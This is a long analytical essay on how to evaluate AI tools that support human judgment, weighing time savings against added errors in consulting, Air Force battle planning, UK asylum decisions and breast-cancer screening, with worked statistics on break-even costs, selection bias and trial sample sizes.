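In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and asked 373 of them to advise a company's chief executive on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The consultants had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 would struggle if someone simply pasted in the material.

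They randomly assigned consultants to work alone, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts.

| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 37.7 minutes | 30.9 minutes | 26.2 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants with GPT-4 and the overview saved 11.5 minutes and made 24.5 more errors per 100 tasks. The break-even error cost λ*, the minutes saved per extra error, is therefore

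$$\lambda^* = \frac{37.7 - 26.2}{0.845 - 0.600} = \frac{11.5}{0.245} \approx 47 \text{ minutes}$$

Using GPT-4 saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong recommendation in less than 47 minutes, slightly longer than the whole task took without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the extra errors is about 14 to 35 per 100, so this break-even time (λ*) could be from 33 to 83 minutes, even if the time saving is exact. A company that invests in the wrong brand will lose far more than that time is worth.

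Measuring productivity as quality per minute, as in some of the legal research, would have hidden the problem, because the unaided consultants produced 1.34 correct recommendations per hour and those with GPT-4 and the overview produced 1.37.

Asking experts to rate the reports would have been even more misleading. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated each recommendation for clarity, coherence and persuasiveness, and they gave higher scores to those written with AI, even when the recommendations were wrong. After adjustment for differences between consultants, wrong answers from the group with GPT-4 and the overview scored about 6.8, while correct answers from unaided consultants averaged 6.0. The 6.8 is a rough estimate, since only about 20 unaided consultants got the answer wrong. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt any quality check that scores the writing without comparing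 it with the evidence.

The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have seen little reason to check work that no client would use. Lijo points out that the published data can't show which explanation is right. The consultants did have some incentive to do well, because the bottom 5% of performers lost a form of recognition that counted towards their bonuses.

### The same time saving with better work

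The other 385 consultants worked on a task that GPT-4 handled well. They had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch in 18 steps, from listing ideas to writing a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more of the steps, reached the last one 25.1% sooner, and received grades 30% to 34% higher.

The size of the quality gain depends on the grader. When GPT-4 marked the answers, it gave AI users 1.2 to 1.3 extra points out of 10, nearly as many as the human graders did. But it gave everyone higher marks, so the percentage gain was only 17% to 19%. Graders with experience in footwear design rated the creativity of the shoe ideas and found a gain of 12% to 14%. All three methods showed an improvement, so the tool was worth using here however serious an error would be.

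AI saved 18% to 30% of the time on the brand problem and 23% to 28% on the shoe task. A manager who saw only those figures couldn't have known that AI made the work better on the shoe task and much worse on the brand problem. The prompting overview raised grades a little on the shoe task, but on the brand problem the people who received it were faster and, if anything, more often wrong than those with GPT-4 alone.

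All the consultants used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023, which is now very old. The 24.5 extra errors per 100 are therefore weak evidence of what would happen with a current model, which might solve the brand problem easily. An evaluator can still use the method by testing a current tool on one task it handles well and one it handles badly, choosing both before the trial begins.

The trial also can't show how often consultants meet problems like the second one. Suppose such problems make up one task in 20, and that AI saves 11.5 minutes on every task but adds errors only on those. That would mean about 1.2 extra errors per 100 tasks, and λ* would rise to about 940 minutes, or almost 16 hours. Whether the tool is worth using could depend entirely on how common such problems are, which consultants can't easily estimate because the two kinds of task look equally hard to them.

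### One exercise, several speedups

The Air Force runs exercises called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Over two weeks in Las Vegas, software teams build tools for part of battle planning, and air battle managers try them in a simulation. The planners produce a *course of action*, a plan that might specify which aircraft will attack a target, with which weapon and what support.

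The second exercise, DASH-2, took place in July 2025 and concerned the choice of weapons for each target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The article combines these into a 400-fold difference in speed, which has two parts:

$$\frac{16 \times 60 \text{ seconds}}{8 \text{ seconds}} \times \frac{10 \text{ plans}}{3 \text{ plans}} = 120 \times 3.3 = 400$$

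The plans arrived 120 times sooner, and there were 3.3 times as many. Extra plans are useful as alternatives, but they don't speed up the decision.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the exercises, gave a much smaller figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). He said the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster. One battle manager said the unaided process took about 10 minutes, not 16. They may have had different problems in mind or started the clock at different points, but neither account explains the difference.

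The eight seconds also do not include the time needed to check the plans. If a battle manager spent one minute on each of the ten plans, the whole process would take a little over ten minutes instead of 16, a time saving of 37%. That would still be useful, since it would produce ten checked plans instead of three.

The plans did need checking. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on Ohlund's team, told reporters that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example of a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloudy weather.

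Both statements can be true, because people make unworkable plans too. But even at equal error rates, a tool that generates more solutions leaves more errors for someone to find. The department reported that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, as with one company's tool, about 90 of every 300 would be invalid. The tools ranked their suggestions, so a battle manager would look at only the first few. Neither the department nor DefenseScoop reports how often those worked, which would be the useful figure.

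The department added that a single change to the algorithm would have raised that company's figure from 70% to more than 90%. Developers can usually fix errors they have already seen, so they would have to test the change on new problems to find out whether it improved the tool.

Practice may also explain part of the gain. The Air Force said the tools made planning seven times faster in the first exercise, without more mistakes. But according to ExecutiveGov, battle managers in that exercise worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the tools, so they could have been faster the second time even without the software. In DASH-2, battle managers also coached the developers between test runs. This made the tools better at handling this kind of scenario, so the final test was easier than a new battle would be.

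### The best tool against the typical planner

DASH-3, held in September 2025, produced the strongest evidence in the Air Force's favour. Six companies and a military team built tools that generated complete plans, including supporting aircraft and timing. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the official account, quotes Ohlund as saying that the tools were up to 90% faster than traditional methods and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

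If the results are taken at face value, the best tool was faster and made far fewer errors, so there was no trade-off between speed and accuracy. Ohlund acknowledged the comparison's limits when Breaking Defense asked about them for *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The Air Force had deliberately put people under pressure and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people often forgot or misremembered parts of it during the exercise.

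The 48% therefore describes people doing unfamiliar work under stress, not experienced planners doing their usual jobs. Wars do produce unfamiliar problems and stress, so the test wasn't unfair. But an office that plans the same kind of mission every day shouldn't expect its staff to be wrong half the time, or expect a tool to double their success rate.

The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the briefing's narratives so that its software could read them. Breaking Defense doesn't report how long this took. If that work takes hours, the tool will be much less useful when new intelligence arrives in the middle of a battle.

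Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans, but neither account of the test identifies the assessors or says whether they knew which plans came from software. That knowledge could have biased their judgments. Both accounts also omit the number of problems and whether anyone played an enemy who reacted to the plans. An attack route that looks sound on paper can fail as soon as the other side moves its air defences.

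It is also unclear what the 97% means for the commander. Suppose a team makes three plans, each with an independent 48% chance of being viable. The chance that at least one is viable is 86%. If the commander can recognise a viable plan, the team will do much better than 48%. If not, even a commander using a tool that is right 97% of the time will occasionally send aircraft on a mission that can't work.

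Most importantly, the percentages compare software with people, so they don't show how much time people save by using the software. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. The figures don't include the time needed to build the other 20%. According to Ohlund, none of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating plans is one of 13 steps towards an order that people can carry out. If all 13 steps took equally long, cutting the time for one by 90% would shorten the whole process by about 7%.

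### How choosing a winner inflates its score

Another weakness of the 97% figure is that it belongs to the best of several tools, and part of a winner's lead is usually luck. Lijo shows how large this effect can be with a simulation in which an AI is right 80% of the time on every task. An evaluator checks ten drafts per task and calls a task "reliable" if at least nine pass. By chance, about 38% of the tasks qualify, and their drafts have an average pass rate of 93%, even though the AI is no better at those tasks than at the rest.

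The same thing happens when evaluators choose between tools. The table shows the average score of the highest-scoring tool among seven hypothetical tools that each produce a viable plan 80% of the time. Each tool makes one plan per problem, and successes and failures are independent.

| Problems in the test | True rate for every tool | Average score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 95% |
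| 20 | 80% | 91% |
| 100 | 80% | about 85% |

With 20 problems, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the seven tools will get 19 or more right. A press office could then announce that the tool was at least 95% accurate, but a buyer who tested it again would most likely find it about 80% accurate.

Luck is very unlikely to explain the whole gap in DASH-3. If all seven tools had a true rate of 48%, the same as the people, the best score on a 20-problem test would have averaged about 63%, far below the observed 97%. The best tool was probably better than the people at these problems, though perhaps by less than the observed 49 percentage points.

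A fairer comparison would compare the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew. An Air Force that plans to buy only one tool has good reason to care about the best, but it should choose that tool using half of the problems and report the tool's score on the other half. In Lijo's simulation, splitting the problems this way brought the inflated 93% back down to 80%.

"Up to 90% faster" also gives only the best speed result, and the fastest tool may not have been the most accurate.

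### Later exercises

In May 2026 the Air Force tested tools for three planning steps together. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, who said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time. That implies a time saving of about 80%. This is one person's estimate, and both the team and the software had improved during the week. But it is more relevant than the 400-fold figure because it describes people working with the tool.

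The battle managers also served as the expert evaluators, with the developers sitting directly behind them. This arrangement helps find faults quickly but is poorly suited to an impartial evaluation. Henley reports that the number and quality of plans rose remarkably in the second week but gives no figures for either. In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that analysis of the data was still under way but early trends showed much faster decisions.

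The Air Force held another exercise that month. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, contains no figures for speed or viability. The problems seem to have been more realistic, with rules on the use of force that changed during the simulation. Ohlund said the exercise focused on game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on other people's choices, and on problems with no perfect answer. Henley doesn't say whether a live opponent took part.

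These problems may be closer to real command decisions, but they are harder to mark. An assessor can look up whether a missile has the range to reach its target, whereas deciding whether a commander was right to hold some aircraft back is itself a judgment task.

During the exercise, software also gave companies and battle managers immediate measurements of how each run went. If those measurements cover speed better than they cover judgment, developers will spend their two weeks improving speed.

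### When a fast plan is better than a good one

The Air Force mainly argues that speed has value of its own in combat. After the first exercise, Colonel Jonathan Zall said the aim was to help operators act "faster and smarter than our adversaries" (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). A mobile missile launcher may be gone in 20 minutes, making even the best plan for destroying it worthless, whereas an asylum claimant's evidence will usually still be there next week.

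A simple model shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a plan works only if it is viable and the target hasn't yet moved. If a share *v* of plans are viable, planning takes *t* minutes, and targets stay in place for *m* minutes on average with a constant chance of leaving, the chance of success is

$$v\,e^{-t/m}$$

If *m* is 20 minutes, people who take 19 minutes and make viable plans 48% of the time succeed in 19% of cases. A tool that takes one minute would match them if only 20% of its plans were viable. If 70% were viable, it would succeed in 67% of cases.

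In this model, five extra minutes of checking would also reduce the chance that the target is still there from 95% to 74%. The extra checking would be worthwhile only if it raised the share of viable plans from 70% to at least 90%.

But in the model, the only harm from a bad plan is a missed target. A bad plan can also lead to the loss of an aircraft and its crew or the deaths of civilians, and then 20% viable would be a terrible standard. The time available also varies. DASH-3 included an airstrike, aircraft whose home base had been damaged, and a disabled Navy ship that needed protection. A commander who has 19 minutes and gets a plan in one minute could use the other 18 to question it. The tool would then save no time, though it might lead to a much better decision.

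### Intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts resemble the consultants more than the battle managers. They read reports of uneven quality and judge what is probably true or likely to happen. Neither Dell'Acqua and colleagues nor the Air Force tested intelligence analysts.

Some military research measures only what experts think of a tool's answers. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three Brazilian fighter pilots rated 15 answers from three AI models on a scale from 1 to 5. When asked why it is better to fly as a section, a small group of fighters, than alone, the three models averaged 4.67, 4.00 and 4.67. The pilots also rated whether the tool's response time was appropriate compared with finding the information in the manual. With three raters, an average moves by 0.33 if one pilot changes one mark by a point. Looking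 up tactics in a textbook also involves much less judgment than using them in the air.

Stronger evidence would come from a trial in which analysts worked with or without AI on questions whose outcomes later became known, such as whether a country will test a missile before the end of the year. Researchers could time the work and score each forecast without relying on opinions of the writing. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

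Such a trial would need about 1,400 independent forecasts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct yes-or-no forecasts from 70% to 65%. Researchers could use past events to avoid waiting for outcomes, but an AI model may have read about those events in its training data, which would make it seem better at forecasting than it is. Lijo avoided this problem in his test of AI reviewers by using company accounts filed after the models' training data had been collected. Intelligence agencies could avoid it by using recent classified cases whose outcomes they know but which never became public.

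## Who bears the costs of faster decisions, and of slow ones?

Analysts usually find out when their forecasts fail, but an asylum caseworker who wrongly refuses a claim may never hear about it, because a tribunal handles the appeal. The asylum pilots measured time only until the caseworker finished, so their time savings leave out the appeal, the claimant's wait and anything else that follows.

### What follows a wrong refusal

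Suppose a caseworker refuses an asylum claim after overlooking a paragraph of the interview transcript in which the claimant describes being arrested and beaten. The claimant can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where an independent judge considers the case. According to *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, 68% of the people refused in 2024–25 appealed. The Home Office warned that this figure could change because its appeals data are unreliable.

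Asylum appeals that ended between April and June 2026 took 72 weeks on average, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Judges allowed 39% of the appeals they decided, close to the 2025 average of 39.5% in AIDA's *Overview of statistical practice*.

Asylum claimants can't normally work while they wait. The government can't remove them while an appeal is pending, and it houses them if they are destitute, as the Migration Observatory's *Asylum hotel numbers remain high as asylum processing cuts one backlog* explains. The Home Office's *Asylum seekers will pay towards costs of accommodation* (2026) puts the cost per person at £23.25 a night in ordinary housing and £144 in a hotel.

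| Cost of one wrong refusal | Who bears it | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | Mostly the tribunal | £4,000 |
| Housing one person for 72 weeks | Home Office accommodation budget | £11,700 (ordinary housing) to £72,600 (hotel) |
| Legal help | Legal aid, charities or the claimant | Varies |
| Lost earnings and uncertainty | The claimant | More than a year |

The £4,000 figure is the least reliable. It comes from a freedom-of-information request by the Conservative Party, reported in GB News' *Failed asylum seekers appealing against rejected claims cost taxpayers £4k per case*, and the legal aid total from the same request doesn't match the National Audit Office's. But even if an appeal actually cost twice that, housing the claimant would cost more.

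If an hour of a caseworker's time costs £25 (an assumed figure), the 23 minutes saved by the summary tool are worth about £9.60 per case. Keeping one wrongly refused person in the cheaper housing while they wait would cost as much as the tool saves on about 1,200 cases. The Home Office pays for both caseworkers and housing, but from different budgets, so a manager of caseworkers could report the saving without seeing the added housing cost.

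### How many refusals are wrong?

The 39% applies only to appeals that judges decided, so it is not an error rate for refusals. According to Thoughts on Immigration's *A quick one from me on the stats*, judges decided 49% of the asylum appeals that ended between July and September 2025, and one side or the other withdrew 37%. At those rates, if 68 of 100 refusals led to an appeal, judges would overturn about 13 of the 100 refusals, and about 25 appeals would be withdrawn.

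Nobody publishes the reasons for withdrawals. The blog argues that in many of them the Home Office must have stopped defending its refusal, since claimants have little incentive to withdraw. Between 13 and 38 of the 100 refusals might therefore be reversed, depending on who withdrew and why. The other 32 refusals never reach a judge.

Some reversals don't mean the caseworker made a mistake. A claimant may have found new evidence, or the situation in their country may have worsened. The National Audit Office notes that delay can change the outcome, because people build a life in Britain while they wait. For claims made between 2007 and 2022, the share granted was on average 20 percentage points higher at the latest decision than at the first, according to the Home Office's *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?* (2026). That gap reflects both corrected errors and changed circumstances.

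None of these figures shows how AI has affected decisions. An appeal that ended in May 2026 after the average wait would have begun around December 2024, when the Home Office was still piloting its search tool. Appeals against refusals made with the summary tool, which went live in April 2026, would on average end in September 2027 or later. Open Rights Group warns that errors from the tools may add to court backlogs. This is plausible, but the group has no outcome data to support it.

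Some appeal results may come sooner because a 24-week timeframe took effect on 12 August 2026 for certain appeals, including those of people in asylum accommodation, according to GMIAU's *Decision times for immigration and asylum appeals* (2026).

### More decisions a day, more errors a day

Suppose an office makes 10 decisions a day and gets 5% of them wrong, or 0.5 a day. A tool that cuts the time per decision by 30% lets it make about 14.3 decisions a day (10 ÷ 0.7).

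| | Decisions per day | Error rate | Errors per day | Errors per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 10 | 5% | 0.50 | 50 |
| With the tool, same error rate | 14.3 | 5% | 0.71 | 50 |
| With the tool, higher error rate | 14.3 | 6% | 0.86 | 60 |
| Higher error rate, no extra decisions | 10 | 6% | 0.60 | 60 |

If the error rate rises by one percentage point, errors per day rise by 71%, but only if staff spend the freed time on more decisions. For a fixed caseload, the number of errors depends only on the error rate, as the last column shows. An office with 1,000 claims and a 5% error rate will make 50 errors whether it takes 100 days or 70.

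The number of errors per day still matters to whoever has to correct them. A tribunal that can hear a fixed number of appeals per day will fall behind if the same 50 errors reach it in 70 days instead of 100. It also has to hear appeals against correct refusals, which arrive faster too.

Something like this happened in Britain before the Home Office piloted either AI tool. In 2023 the department made more than four times as many initial asylum decisions as in 2022, to clear a backlog that ministers had promised to end. The National Audit Office found that the department had relaxed its recruitment and hired some people ill-suited to complex decisions, which affected the quality of decisions and probably created more work for the tribunal. Local councils also had to help more homeless refugees, because people granted asylum had 28 days to leave their government housing.

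The queue for first decisions has since shrunk from nearly 119,000 people in July 2024 to 41,000, according to the Home Office's *How the government has gripped the migration system in 6 charts* (2026). But *UK asylum appeals backlog climbs to new record high* (Jones, 2026) reports that open asylum appeals reached a record 90,341 at the end of June 2026. One appeal can cover a whole family. Figures in Right to Remain's *What we know so far about the new 24-week timetable* imply about 1.3 people per appeal, so roughly 117,000 people are waiting for the tribunal, almost as many as were waiting for a first decision in July 2024.

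Speed isn't the only cause, because the Home Office now refuses a larger share of claims. But many people have just moved from one queue to the other. The first queue has fallen by about two thirds, while the number of people in asylum accommodation has fallen by only 8% since the 2024 election.

The tribunal cleared about 8,800 asylum appeals between April and June 2026, 43% more than a year earlier. It received about 11,700, which was 20% fewer than a year earlier but still more than it cleared. Clearing the existing queue at this pace would take about two and a half years even if no new appeals arrived. EIN's *Public Accounts Committee warns asylum system is failing to cope* quotes a committee of MPs, which concluded that higher caseworking productivity had created new bottlenecks because the appeals system lacked the capacity to match it.

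*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in Britain and the United States, conducted for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The paper concludes that when AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

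The scientists estimated both the hours and the backlogs themselves. A longer list of ideas isn't necessarily bad if it lets a laboratory choose better ones, but an asylum tribunal can't ignore the weaker half of its appeals.

### Why a short pilot misses these costs

Each phase of the summary tool's pilot lasted about two months, while an average appeal takes more than 16 months. Even when an appeal succeeds, the people evaluating the tool may not find out. The National Audit Office found that Home Office teams reviewed appeal outcomes ad hoc but had no formal system for learning from successful appeals.

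Many errors never lead to an appeal. More than half of asylum claimants can't get a legal aid lawyer, according to ILPA's *Second Reading Briefing Immigration Asylum Bill* (2026), and Asylum Aid reports that 63% of people in England and Wales have no legal aid provider for asylum cases in their area. If a tool makes more mistakes with claimants who struggle to explain themselves, more of its errors will fall on the people least able to challenge them.

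A third problem is that a tool can repeat the same mistake. Suppose it always leaves out a detail, such as a particular kind of threat, that matters in one claim out of 500. A pilot with 334 assisted cases, the number logged for the summary tool, has about a 51% chance of including no such claim. But a year with 96,000 decisions, the number the Home Office reported in November 2026, would include about 192. If caseworkers reading on their own missed the detail one time in ten, they would miss it in about 19 of those claims. The tool would leave it out of all 192 summaries, so caseworkers would have to find it in the transcripts.

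The one advantage of a shared mistake is that a developer can fix it for everyone at once. Correcting the same habit in hundreds of caseworkers would take much longer. But someone has to notice the pattern first. Only some of the 192 claims would end in a wrong refusal and an appeal, and those appeals would be scattered among different judges over many months.

### Do people lose the skill to work unaided?

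Even if every assisted decision were correct, people who rely on a tool could gradually get worse at the work they no longer practise, including checking the tool.

The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

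The study was observational and had no comparison centres that never adopted AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out, in comments to the Science Media Centre, that the total number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have been more tired or more rushed. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier unaided rate. Since AI usually helps doctors find more adenomas, either they had lost a lot of skill very quickly, or the workload or the patients had changed. Because the drop came within three months, a change in workload or patients is at least as likely as a loss of skill.

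Evidence from aviation suggests that thinking skills may fade before manual ones. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' manual control was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. An asylum decision has more in common with those tasks than with holding an aircraft level.

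New staff may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with AI were not significantly faster and scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others. A large share of asylum caseworkers will learn the job with AI tools already in place. The Home Office lost almost 35% of its asylum caseworkers in 2024–25, and managers told the National Audit Office that a new one needs about seven months to become fully effective.

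Lost skill would also make a tool look better. Suppose unaided caseworkers slow down from 72 minutes per transcript to 80 because they are out of practice, while those with the tool still take 49. The measured saving would rise from 32% to 39%, although the tool had not improved. To avoid this, an evaluator needs to keep a record of the original unaided times and have some staff who still practise without the tool.

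### When delay does more harm than errors

Slow decisions also harm people, including those whose claims eventually succeed. *When lives are put on hold* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Lawrence, 2016) found that each additional year refugees in Switzerland waited for an asylum decision reduced their later employment rate by 4 to 5 percentage points, a drop of 16% to 23% relative to the average. In Britain, the National Audit Office's *Four critical requirements needed for a fair efficient asylum system* reported that, among 5,000 people who had claimed asylum in January 2023, 56% still had no final outcome almost three years later.

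Delay can be fatal in medicine. *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay* (Hanna, King and colleagues, 2020) combined 34 studies and found that each four-week delay in cancer surgery was associated with a 6% to 8% higher risk of death. The studies were observational, so the patients who waited may have differed in other ways. If the delay itself raises the risk, a faster process can save lives even if it makes more mistakes.

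Among 1,000 cancer patients, of whom 200 would die within a few years even with prompt surgery, a four-week delay would add about 11 to 14 deaths. If a hospital could eliminate the delay by reading scans faster, but missed the cancer in five more patients as a result, there would still be fewer deaths overall, even if all five died. This assumes that operating theatres can take the patients four weeks earlier. If surgeons are already fully booked, faster readings would add the five missed cancers without preventing any deaths.

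Speed is also worth more when errors are easy to correct. Sidhu and Merluzzi (2026), in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, describe how Wisconsin used AI to shorten the wait for occupational licences, which nurses, contractors and cosmetologists need before they can start work. The state issued 35% more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period, which added an estimated $54 million in wages. Sidhu and Merluzzi don't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes. A nurse wrongly turned down over a missing certificate can probably send it again the next week, so a few more errors of that kind would do little harm compared with the benefit of everyone else starting work sooner.

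In asylum cases, the time saved by faster decisions can be compared with the extra waiting caused by wrong refusals. A wrongly refused person who appeals and wins waits about 72 weeks (504 days) longer. If a faster process causes one extra wrong refusal per 100 claims, the average wait for a first decision has to fall by just over five days to keep total waiting from rising.

The summary tool might achieve that. With 41,000 people in the queue and about 116,000 receiving a first decision each year, someone joining the queue waits about 129 days. If a decision takes six hours (the invented figure used earlier), saving 23 minutes on each one allows about 7% more decisions and shortens the wait by about eight days. On these figures, total waiting would still fall if the office made one extra wrong refusal per 100 claims, but not if it made two.

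The result is less favourable once the tribunal is included. People who are refused sooner and then appeal just join the tribunal's queue sooner, so they may not get a final answer any earlier. If the only people who benefit are the 38% of claimants granted asylum at the first decision, their wait has to fall by about 13 days to make up for one extra wrong refusal per 100 claims, so eight days isn't enough. The calculation also treats a wrong refusal as nothing worse than a long wait, which is true only for people who appeal and win.

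If appeals were faster, a smaller cut in first waits would make up for each wrong refusal. If the tribunal took 24 weeks instead of 72, each wrong refusal would add 168 days of waiting. Shortening everyone's first wait by less than two days would then offset one wrong refusal per 100 claims. Claimants would also have only 24 weeks to find a lawyer and gather their evidence.

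## How should AI support for judgment be evaluated?

In a pilot of its summary tool, the Home Office found no difference in decision quality between asylum caseworkers who used the tool and those who did not. But the pilot was probably too small to detect even a noticeable decline in quality. To learn more, an evaluator has to decide in advance how many decisions to check and what result would show that quality had not declined.

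### How many decisions does an evaluator need to check?

*Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If a share $p_1$ of decisions is flawed without the tool and $p_2$ with it, the number of decisions needed in each group is about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

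The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For a rise from 5% to 8%,

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{0.0475 + 0.0736}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}060$$

The asylum caseworkers logged 334 cases with the summary tool and 95 without. Even if assessors had marked every decision, they would have had only about a 20% chance of detecting such a rise. They would have had an 80% chance only if the share of flawed decisions had risen from 5% to about 13%. The department marked only a dip-sample, so its chance was probably lower.

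Detecting a smaller effect takes far more decisions, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6.5% takes about 3,800 decisions per group. The number needed also depends on the starting rate. Assessors rated almost half of the Home Office's decisions less than satisfactory, and detecting a rise from 49% to 52% takes about 4,400 per group.

The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent, but a careless caseworker makes many flawed ones. If each person in a trial decides *m* cases and the correlation between their cases is ρ, the evaluator has to multiply the sample by

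$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 20 cases per caseworker and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the evaluation needs almost 2,100 decisions per group instead of 1,060. An evaluator can avoid most of this increase by randomly assigning cases, rather than caseworkers, to the tool. Each caseworker then handles some cases with the tool and some without it, so their personal habits affect both groups equally.

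### Proving that a tool is not worse

An ordinary trial looks for a difference, so a small one is more likely to report "no significant difference". This is convenient for anyone who wants to deploy the tool. A *non-inferiority trial* puts the burden of proof on the tool. It is designed to show that a new way of working is not worse than the old by more than a margin fixed in advance. The tool passes only if the whole confidence interval for the extra flawed decisions lies below the margin. With a margin of three extra flawed decisions per 100, some invented results would read as follows:

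| Extra flawed decisions per 100 (95% confidence interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −1 to 2 | Passes |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | Passes, although the tool makes decisions slightly worse |
| −2 to 5 | Inconclusive |
| 4 to 8 | Fails |

A small trial produces a wide confidence interval, so the tool usually won't pass. If 5% of decisions are flawed with or without the tool, a trial needs about 830 decisions per group to give the tool an 80% chance of passing with a margin of three percentage points, and about 7,500 with a margin of one point.

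A wide margin therefore makes a trial cheaper and easier to pass, so the choice shouldn't be left to the vendor or to a department that has already budgeted for the savings. For asylum decisions, a panel could include tribunal judges, claimants' lawyers and people who have been through the system, as well as the department. The panel should publish the margin before anyone sees results. It should also compare the margin with the existing error rate, because if five decisions in 100 are already flawed, allowing three more means accepting a 60% increase.

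A tool can still pass because the evaluation was careless. If staff in the assisted group ignore the tool, the two groups will look alike. Poor assessors also make the groups look more alike than they are. If they miss half of all flaws, a true rise of three percentage points in flawed decisions would appear as a rise of 1.5. The evaluator should therefore report how often staff used the tool, and include some decisions with known flaws in the sample without telling the assessors.

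### The MASAI breast-screening trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial measured both workload and patient outcomes, on a far larger scale than any trial of legal or administrative work. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial tested whether AI could identify the mammograms that only one radiologist needs to read.

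In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how software randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the images without the marks. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

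The second reading went to mammograms that scored 10. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, these made up 7% of mammograms and contained 208 of the 244 cancers found.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

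Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers at screening (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%).

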